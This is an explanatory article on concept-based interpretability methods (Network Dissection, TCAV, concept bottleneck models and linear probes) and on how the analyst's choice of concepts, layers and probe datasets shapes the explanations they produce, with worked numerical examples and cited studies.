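# How the choice of human-defined concepts shapes interpretability conclusions

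## How concept-based explanations work and what the analyst supplies

Concept-based interpretability methods explain neural networks in terms of *concepts*, which are properties that a person can name or show by examples. An eye doctor may want to know whether a network that grades retinal scans relies on the tiny aneurysms that doctors look for. A birdwatcher may want to know whether a network that identifies species responds to the shape of the beak. The concepts here are "aneurysm" and "has a curved beak." The best-known methods for explaining trained image classifiers in this way date from 2017, and researchers now use closely related methods on large language models.

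Many earlier explanation methods worked with pixels. A saliency map, for instance, colours each pixel of a picture by how strongly the network's answer depends on it. The viewer must then work out what the coloured areas mean, which people do badly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on pictures with captions printed on them, then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much the picture and the caption had each mattered to the network. Participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

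A concept-based method returns a word instead of a coloured patch, and somebody has to supply that word first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and then try to work out what each piece does. In the concept-based approach, researchers start with a list of properties the network might use, called the *concept vocabulary*, and search for pieces that match. People usually write this list before anyone has looked inside the network, so the explanation depends on the list as well as on the network.

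### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. For example, a layer might produce 512 numbers for a photograph of a zebra and a different 512 for a photograph of a taxi. Each place in the list belongs to one neuron, or unit. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a unit computes its number at many positions across the picture. The the resulting coarse grid, called an activation map, has high values wherever the pattern that drives the unit occurs. A language model computes a separate list for every token, which is a word or piece of a word. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers.

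Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions, where inputs that produce similar activations lie close together. A *direction* in this space is also a list of 512 numbers. The dot product *a · v* measures how far an activation *a* lies along a direction *v*. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Most of the methods assume, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) states, that the concept is present in the activations as a direction that an analyst can read off. For example, one direction might run from pictures without stripes towards pictures with stripes. Nobody designs these directions, so an analyst has to test, for each concept and each network, whether training has produced one. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from the network's space to a second space whose axes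 are human concepts, and they concede that no such function will cover every concept people have.

### Network Dissection

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single neuron. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure that names each unit in an image network where possible.

Network dissection starts with a dataset called Broden (short for Broadly and Densely Labeled), which Bau and colleagues assembled from five earlier collections. Broden covers about 1,200 concepts, mostly objects and scenes, along with parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Labels for objects, parts and materials mark the pixels where the concept appears, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. Every pixel is also labelled with one of eleven common colour names.

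In Broden, one pixel can have several labels. A black pixel that an earlier collection had marked "left front cat leg" counts as cat, leg and black. Bau and colleagues merged labels that differ only in position, so "left" and "front" drop out. Because of this small choice of *ontology*, the way a vocabulary divides up its subject, the procedure cannot label any neuron as a detector of left legs.

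The analyst runs every Broden picture through the network and records the activation map of each unit *k*. Next comes a threshold *T*<sub>k</sub>, set so that the unit's activation exceeds it at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. The map is much coarser than the picture, so the procedure stretches it to full size by interpolation and keeps the regions at or above the threshold. Call the result *M*<sub>k</sub>(*x*), the unit's active region in picture *x*, and call the labelled pixels for concept *c* in the same picture *L*<sub>c</sub>(*x*). The score is the intersection over union of the two:

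$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts pixels that lie in both regions, and the denominator counts pixels that lie in at least one. Both sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as *c*. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the name of the highest-scoring one.

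That threshold is lenient. Suppose a unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels and all the lamps in the dataset cover 3,000. If 400 pixels overlap, the score is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. But an overlap of only 160 pixels still gives 0.042, which is enough to label the unit "lamp" even though 84% of its strongest activity falls on something else. Bau and colleagues note that a different threshold changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the label on a particular unit.

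The fixed 0.5% also makes the score depend on the size of the concept. If sky filled a fifth of the labelled area, a unit whose active region lay entirely within sky would score at most about 0.005 / 0.2, or 0.025, too low for the unit to be labelled "sky". A unit is more likely to match a concept whose mask is about as large as its own active region, so the choice to label whole objects or their parts affects which matches are likely before any network is examined.

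Bau and colleagues tested the automatic names by showing people the image patches that most activated each unit and asking whether a given phrase described most of them. They restricted the comparison to units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak result in the early layers to the dataset, whose colours and textures were enough to describe only a minority of the units there. They write that the dissection "works only as well as the underlying data set". They also show a unit that the procedure named "crosswalk" and a person had named "horizontal lines".

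There is some evidence that single neurons are worth examining. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, which keeps all the information but mixes the neurons together, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. The network's own neurons therefore match Broden's concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, though this does not mean that every concept has its own neuron.

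### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues dropped the restriction to single neurons. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), finds a direction for a concept from examples and measures whether moving along that direction raises the network's score for some class. Their standard example uses the concept "striped" and the class "zebra".

The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets with a flat boundary in activation space, so that most of the striped examples fall on one side. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the *concept activation vector*, *v*. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed no more than 30 pictures of a concept,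 collected with a search engine.

Now the zebras come in. Write *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) for the activations of picture *x* at layer *l*, and *h*<sub>l,k</sub> for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class *k*. The sensitivity of the class to the concept *C* at picture *x* is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v$$

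In words: push the activations a tiny distance in the striped direction and see whether the zebra score goes up or down. The gradient ∇*h* lists how much the score changes as each neuron's activation changes, so its dot product with *v* gives the answer directly. The TCAV score is then the share of the class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive. If the class has *n* pictures, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, that is

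$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{\text{number of pictures } x_i \text{ with positive sensitivity}}{n}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes nearly all the pictures towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes nearly all of them away, and a score of 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

In an invented example, a layer has just two neurons, and its average activations are (5, 2) for the striped photographs and (2, 6) for the random ones. The quickest way to get a vector is to subtract the random average from the striped one. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) recommends this over training a classifier when the aim is a stable vector. The difference is (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) after scaling to length one. The middle columns of the table give the gradients for ten zebra pictures and their sensitivities to this vector.

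| Zebra picture | Gradient | Sensitivity, first random set | Sensitivity, second random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 | (2, 1) | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 6 | (3, 2) | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| 7 | (1, 0.7) | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| 8 | (1, 0.8) | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| 9 | (1, 2) | −1.00 | −1.13 |
| 10 | (0, 1) | −0.80 | −0.84 |
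| **TCAV score** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

With the first random set, seven of the ten sensitivities are positive, giving a score of 0.7, so stripes seem to push the network towards predicting zebra. Then the analyst draws fresh random photographs, whose average activations are (2.4, 6). The vector turns by less than four degrees, pictures 6 and 7 change sign, and the score drops to 0.5, which means no consistent effect. The network, the striped photographs and the zebra pictures are unchanged. Wenkmann and Garreau give these two values as results that a practitioner might get from two runs of the same analysis.

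Any set of pictures yields a vector, so a vector can be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, and discard concepts that fail. "Dotted", for example, had scored high for zebras at some layers but was discarded after this test. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the scores of vectors learned from purely random pictures as the baseline. With either baseline, even a small difference can be statistically significant when there are hundreds of runs.

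Using more random pictures per run does not remove the instability. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* as the number *N* of random examples grows. The variance of the score often levels off, because the sensitivity of some pictures is close to zero and keeps changing sign between runs. They advise averaging over many runs of modest size. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) changes how each picture is counted. It replaces the usual 0 or 1 with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and α sets its steepness, so a sensitivity *S* near zero counts as about one half. With α = 1, the two random sets in the table give 0.60 and 0.56 instead of 0.7 and 0.5.

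Schnoor and colleagues also distinguish between whether a layer encodes a concept and whether the network uses it. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence about the first, and the sensitivities are evidence about the second. But the sensitivities can be misleading. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes, then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on colour. "Red" still received a high score, because the red vector had come to resemble the triangle vector.

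### Concept bottleneck models

Network Dissection and TCAV both start from a finished network, which may never have learned the analyst's concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts in from the start. Their network first predicts a set of listed concepts from the input, and then predicts the answer from those concept values alone. If *g* maps the input *x* to *k* concept values and *f* maps concept values to an answer, the prediction is

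$$\hat{y}=f(g(x)).$$

The model predicts the answer from the *k* concepts alone, hence the name "bottleneck". The training data must therefore include a label for each concept as well as for the answer.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, the network grades the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting ten concepts assessed by radiologists, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. In the second, it identifies 200 bird species from photographs by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The bird attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues set each one by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, including any that don't.

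There are three ways to train the two halves. An *independent* bottleneck separately fits *g* to the concept labels and *f* to the true concept values. A *sequential* one fits *g* first, then fits *f* to *g*'s predictions. A *joint* one trains both at once on the sum of the answer error and the concept error, with the concept error weighted by λ. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint model had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the bird task, the joint model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, getting 19.9% of species wrong against 17.5%, and the independent model got 24.0% wrong.

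In return, the analyst can correct a concept at test time. If the model predicts a bone spur but the radiologist sees that the mark is an artefact of the scan, she can overwrite that value, and *f* recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the bird photographs, they corrected related attributes together, such as all those describing wing colour, and only when that part of the bird was visible.

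Corrections help only if the concept values mean what their names suggest. When Koh and colleagues trained the knee model with a very low λ, which gave predicting the grade much more weight than predicting the concepts, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the grade predictions slightly less accurate. The units were still named after clinical signs, but the rest of the model was using other information they carried.

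The same experiments give reason to doubt that an ordinary network contains the concepts an analyst hopes to find. Linear classifiers trained on the ordinary knee network's activations recovered the ten clinical concepts with an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models.

### Linear probes on language models

Such a classifier is called a *probe*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without disturbing what they measure. For the activations *h* at a layer, the probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Training adjusts only the weights *W* and offsets *b*, and softmax turns the results into probabilities over the possible labels. For a concept that is either present or absent, the probe reduces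 to one direction *w*, an offset *b* and a cut-off. Alain and Bengio present a probe as a way to answer a question with a blank to fill in: is there any information about factor "____" in this part of the model?

The analyst supplies the concepts. In work on language, these were for a long time usually grammatical. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic idea of probing as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. The labels come from linguists' annotation schemes, even in current work. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) takes the labels for its twelve probing tasks from Universal Dependencies, a standard scheme for marking parts of speech and grammatical relations.

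More abstract concepts need a purpose-built dataset. To build probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, wrote a definition of each concept and gave it to a language model. The model produced pairs of short texts modelled on sentences from old books, with the concept present in only one text of each pair. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The texts in a pair have matching forms to keep the probe from picking up on sentence structure.

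A prompted language model then relabelled every text according to the definition. Abdelwahab and colleagues revised its prompt until it agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time on at least 360 texts, and kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. That left 11,854 examples for ambition. They ran these through Llama-3-8B and trained a probe on each layer's activations, using either the last token's activations or the average over all tokens. With the last token, accuracy was well above chance at every layer except the initial embedding, which encodes that token without its context.

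A probe's high accuracy can overstate what the model has learned, because the probe learns too. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the layers of a network with random weights cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. As a check, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gave every word type a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising words. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference of 26.0 points, which they call selectivity, is a better guide to what the model has learned than the 97.2% accuracy.

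Even a selective probe shows only a correlation. Sharkey and colleagues stress that activations can carry information about a concept without the network ever using that information to produce its output, and they would treat a probe's result as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the network. They also point out that a probe can find only concepts that somebody was looking for and had defined well enough to label.

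### What the analyst chooses

All four methods need a vocabulary of concepts at some *granularity*, which is how finely the vocabulary divides its subject (animal, bird or beak, for example). They also need examples that show the concept, contrasting examples, and labels that distinguish the two. For images, it also matters which region a label covers. For Network Dissection, TCAV and most probes, the *probe dataset* is the set of labelled examples that the analyst runs through the trained model.

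| Choice | Network Dissection | TCAV | Concept bottleneck model | Linear probe on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Broden's roughly 1,200 words | Whichever concepts the analyst decides to test | A list fixed before training | One property per probe |
| Granularity | "Cat" and "leg", but no "left leg" | "Striped", or only narrow vertical stripes | "Bone spur" as one concept, or one for each site | "Noun", or singular and plural nouns apart |
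| Positive examples | Pixels marked with the concept | A set of pictures, sometimes as few as 30 | Training inputs that have the concept | Texts or words that have it |
| Contrasting examples | Other pixels in pictures labelled for the same category | Random pictures, or pictures of rival concepts | Training inputs that lack the concept | Texts or words that lack it |
| Labels | Annotations merged from five collections | Membership of the set | Expert grades, or a vote within each class | Linguists' annotations, or a prompted language model |
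| Region | Outlines of objects, parts and materials | Normally the whole picture | Normally the whole picture | The last token, or an average over tokens |

The analyst also chooses which layer to examine in every method that looks inside a trained network. Nicolson and colleagues found a synthetic class for which the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next.

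A vector learned from positive examples of a concept also reflects whatever else those examples have in common. Kim and colleagues learned a vector from pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three showed pinstripes. The vector had picked up something about suits or ties, which appear in photographs of chief executives but are not part of the meaning of "CEO".

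Contrasting examples get less attention than examples of the concept, but can matter as much. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for the signs that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. With random skin pictures as the contrast, the classifiers were right only 50 to 65% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% with pictures in which an expert had marked the sign as absent. But the vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were now often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because both had been trained against the same "absent" pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that they could not interpret the TCAV scores for these signs. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) that swapping the whole probe dataset also changes explanations.

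An explanation can only use concepts in the analyst's vocabulary. Suppose a network that identifies birds of prey has a neuron that fires only on hooked beaks, and its active regions across the probe dataset total 1,000 pixels. An analyst runs Network Dissection with the words "bird", "tree" and "sky". All 1,000 pixels lie on birds, which cover 20,000 pixels, so "bird" scores 0.05, passes the cut-off of 0.04, and becomes the neuron's name. If the analyst adds "beak" to the list, the name changes. Beaks cover 2,000 pixels, of which 900 overlap with the neuron's regions, so "beak" scores 900 / 2,100, or 0.43. If the list also included "hooked beak", covering 1,000 pixels with 850 in the overlap, that would become the name, with a score of 0.74. With only "tree" and "sky" on the list, the analyst would have classified the neuron as uninterpretable.

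TCAV would do no better for the first analyst, because nobody would have collected pictures of hooked beaks to test. Nobody would have trained a probe for hooked beaks either, and a bottleneck model without that concept would have to tell hawks from pigeons by other attributes. The first analyst's label isn't false, since the neuron fires only on birds, but someone who read "bird" in the results would wrongly expect it to fire on a sparrow.

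## Changing the probe dataset while keeping the model fixed

If a concept-based explanation depended only on the network, replacing one set of labelled pictures with another would change the explanation very little. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. They explained it once with ADE20k, which has 19,733 pictures, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

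### One scene classifier, two explanations

The simplest of the three methods uses the network's predictions but not its internal workings. The analyst records the network's predicted scene for each probe picture, then fits a linear formula that predicts this scene from the picture's labelled objects. The objects with the largest weights form the explanation. With ADE20k, the explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, it was plaything and road. For "corn field", ADE20k gave field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gave tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. The two explanations for "bedroom" were more alike, since both included "bed".

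Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so Pascal offers many more chances for a dog to turn up in a picture that the network calls a corn field. This difference could explain the Pascal result, which on its own might suggest that the network takes dogs as evidence of farmland. The pictures also differ in ways that the labels don't record. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k's show whole rooms.

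The strange answer for the hockey arena may also come from a lack of suitable words. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, point out that nobody can confidently estimate the importance of a concept that is missing from the probe dataset. They also proved that an ordinary linear fit can give large weights to irrelevant concepts when the relevant ones are absent. Suppose a scene score depends only on ice, and the analyst has measurements of just two concepts, each of which is nearly all unrelated background:

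- road = 0.02 × ice + 0.98 × background
- plaything = 0.01 × ice + 0.99 × background

Then 99 × road − 98 × plaything equals ice exactly, because the background cancels out. The fit is perfect, and both concepts look very important.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights and keeps the explanation short. But when several concepts tend to occur together, the penalty keeps one and drops the others more or less arbitrarily, a known problem that *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) raises for probes on neurons. Two random halves of ADE20k might therefore also produce somewhat different lists of concepts, and this instability probably accounts for some of the gap between ADE20k and Pascal.

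### New names for the same neurons

The second method was Network Dissection. In the network's penultimate layer, 123 neurons passed the overlap threshold of 0.04 for a name with both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of these neurons received very different names, but they count 69 in their appendix, which lists every neuron. The table shows six of the 69, with their names and overlap scores for each dataset.

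| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | Scores on ADE20k (first name, second name) | Scores on Pascal (first name, second name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069, 0.011 | 0.000, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042, 0.000 | 0.005, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | TV monitor | 0.193, 0.000 | 0.006, 0.086 |
| 126 | stove | bottle | 0.064, 0.029 | 0.005, 0.163 |
| 383 | bed | curtain | 0.069, 0.064 | 0.010, 0.079 |
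| 337 | water | boat | 0.072, 0.031 | 0.053, 0.109 |

Some of these changes are between related concepts. Boats usually sit on water, and two of the 69 neurons changed from "car" to "bus". The connection between a pool table and a horse is less obvious.

These neurons may be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset revealing only one. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring both names in both datasets, and found only seven neurons for which both passed the threshold. But 20 of the 69 neurons had the Pascal name "bus", "tvmonitor" or "airplane", and these words always scored exactly zero on ADE20k. ADE20k has the labels "autobus" and "plane", so at least some of the zeros probably come from a difference in wording, which weakens the test.

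Differences in wording don't explain every change in label, though. On ADE20k, the best label for neuron 257 was "tent", with a score of 0.042, so "autobus" must have scored no higher than that. On Pascal, the neuron matched buses with a score of 0.279. This is probably because Network Dissection selects the neuron's top 0.5% of positions separately for each dataset. Nearly all of these positions can lie on buses if the dataset has many of them, but if it has very few, most must fall on things that activate the neuron less. A neuron's label can therefore change from "bus" to "tent" without any change in how the neuron behaves.

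Because a neuron's name can change with the probe dataset, an analyst who has tested the neuron on one dataset should not expect its name to hold on another. A changed name doesn't prove that the neuron lacks a stable meaning.

### Different vectors for the same word

For the third method, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned concept activation vectors for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets, such as "ceiling", "chair" and "rock". They compared the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for each concept by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.087 in their results table and 0.078 in their text, and both correspond to an angle of about 85 degrees. "Ceiling" had the most similar vectors, at 0.267, and "rock" had a slightly negative similarity.

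The vectors were nevertheless good at recognising their concepts. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random picture with the concept higher than a random picture without it. The average AUC was 92.0% for the ADE20k vectors and 88.1% for the Pascal ones.

These results are compatible because a concept can affect many neurons at once. Suppose that rocks raise the activations of neurons 1 and 2 by the same amount. A classifier can then detect rocks with the vector (1, 0), which uses only neuron 1, or with (0, 1), which uses only neuron 2. Both vectors work, but their cosine similarity is zero. If the network's score for "mountain" depends only on neuron 1, TCAV will show that rocks affect that score if it uses the first vector, but not if it uses the second.

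Low similarity makes such contradictions possible but doesn't prove that they occur. Two vectors at right angles can both have a positive effect on a class, which would give similar TCAV scores. A high AUC within each dataset also doesn't show whether the ADE20k vector for "rock" would detect rocks in Pascal's photographs. An analyst could test the vector on those photographs, which would be more informative than measuring the angle between the vectors.

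Some evidence suggests that concept vectors also encode what usually surrounds a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) collected pictures that concept classifiers had wrongly accepted. Sky seemed to matter for "building", and roads and buildings for "car". If so, two datasets with cars photographed in different places would yield different vectors. But vectors can differ even when they are fitted to the same pictures. When *Probing the Probes* compared two ways of fitting vectors for 148 concepts, the vectors were nearly identical with 10 training examples and clearly different with 50.

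Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how much each probe dataset differs from the network's training pictures. They erased the network's last layer and retrained it on the probe pictures to reproduce the network's original predictions. The new layer could use all the features in the layer below, but it matched only 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. In a similar test on a bird classifier, with probe pictures much like its training data, the new layer matched 89.3%. They treat each figure as an upper limit on how much of the model an explanation from that probe dataset can capture, and advise analysts to choose probe pictures that resemble the training data.

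### Neuron 221 in BERT

Replacing ADE20k with Pascal changes both the pictures and the available words, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. An experiment on language avoids this problem because people described what they saw in their own words. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences through it and recorded the 768 numbers that its final layer computes for a marker at the start of each sentence. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages prepared for question answering, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

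A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have confidently reached a quite specific interpretation.

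To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held those for a random direction in the activation space, and the rest held random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Two annotators looked for patterns in each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three sentences to count.

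| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average sentences in a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns everywhere. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

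The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that repeats these figures, notes that the original paper gave no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 61 to 91% for neurons and 66 to 91% for random directions, so the experiment could have missed an advantage for neurons of nearly 20 percentage points. The result also seems to conflict with the rotation test by Bau and colleagues, in which mixing the neurons of an image network removed most of the matches with Broden's concepts. However, the two tests used different kinds of network and different standards for a match. Bau and colleagues required a direction to overlap with a listed concept across a whole dataset, while an annotator reading ten sentences could accept any property they shared, even their length.

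### Why random directions look meaningful

In each of the four collections, similar sentences lie near each other in the model's activation space. The ten sentences furthest along a given direction will therefore resemble each other within any one collection, but the top sentences from different collections may have nothing in common. The same holds for other directions, including ones chosen at random.

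BERT's activation space has both features. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy, so the collections occupy separate regions. Within a region, sentences with similar activations tend to be about similar things. To check whether this local similarity could explain the patterns, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances was 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for directions where they had not.

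"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways a model could represent a concept. A *global* concept becomes steadily more common along some direction from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster with no associated direction. To look for the first two, the paper sorts each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checks whether a given word becomes steadily more or less common across the groups. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of word-neuron pairs. Within a single dataset, between 23 and 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did so in all four datasets.

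That 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once. Some of BERT's directions therefore carry the same information in all four, although the words involved are mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "are". A neuron may well encode something stable that its top ten sentences don't show.

Unusual sentences add to the confusion. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion persisted even after the most distant 1% or 10% were removed. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, with one averaging 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

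These results come from one model and mainly its final layer, with only an informal look at layers 2 and 7. They are strong evidence against naming a neuron from its top examples in one dataset. They provide much less evidence about methods that also examine moderate and low activations, or that intervene on the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) draws on the experiment to recommend choosing the probe dataset carefully or confirming an explanation on several.

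### Layers, positions and contrasting pictures

Concept vectors can change even when the probe dataset stays the same, for example when the analyst chooses a different layer. Nicolson and colleagues tested "striped" in a ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family as the scene classifier, and could recognise stripes with more than 96% accuracy at every layer they tried. Using TCAV, they found that stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but found no influence at earlier layers.

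To see how often layers disagree, they checked whether the TCAV scores for each pair of a concept and a class fell on the same side of the random baseline across layers. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they split evenly. Layers mostly agreed, with an average of 0.84 on their synthetic pictures and 0.87 on ordinary photographs, but 23% of the synthetic cases and 14% of the photographic ones scored 0.5 or less.

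Such disagreements need not be errors. Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors at two layers can have exactly the same effect on a network only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic function whose period matches the concept vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet that condition. TCAV at two layers therefore tests two somewhat different versions of "striped", so an analyst who reports only one layer is choosing one version of the concept.

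The position of the concept in the probe pictures also matters, because a concept vector in a convolutional network can have separate entries for different parts of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They then learned one vector from pictures with stripes on the left and another from pictures with stripes on the right, though both sets could be labelled "striped". The left-hand vector had a high TCAV score for this class, while the right-hand one often did no better than random vectors.

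A probe dataset can skew a concept vector by accident. In one study of skin cancer images, the vector for "dark borders" was strongest along the top edge of the picture, which suggested that the probe pictures mostly had their borders there. Flipping the pictures at random made the classifier more accurate and produced significant TCAV scores at more layers. The vector was still stronger along one edge, though, so the network itself may have represented borders unevenly.

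The last source of variation is the random pictures used as a contrast. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that adding more of them makes the concept vector more stable, assuming that the vector approaches a fixed limit. Their preferred remedy is to average the TCAV score over *s* independent runs, which divides its variance by *s*. The number of concept pictures also matters, and *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60, twice the 30 that Kim and colleagues sometimes used.

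These remedies reduce the variation caused by which random pictures are drawn. But the vector that the estimates converge to still depends on the analyst's choice of concept pictures and of the collection that supplies the random ones. An analyst who draws random pictures from ADE20k may converge on a different vector from one who draws them from Pascal.

The same distinction applies to neuron names. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score measured on a probe dataset can stray from its true value. If the score is the AUC, the probe dataset has *n* pictures and a share ρ of them contain the concept, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

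$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}.$$

For the concept "dog" at 95% confidence, the limit on the error is 0.14 with ADE20k, where 0.5% of the pictures show dogs, and 0.04 with Pascal, where 12.0% do, even though Pascal is only about half the size. An analyst who searches a vocabulary of 1,200 concepts for the best match has more chances to be misled, so the limits for a concept as common as "dog" grow to 0.23 with ADE20k and 0.07 with Pascal.

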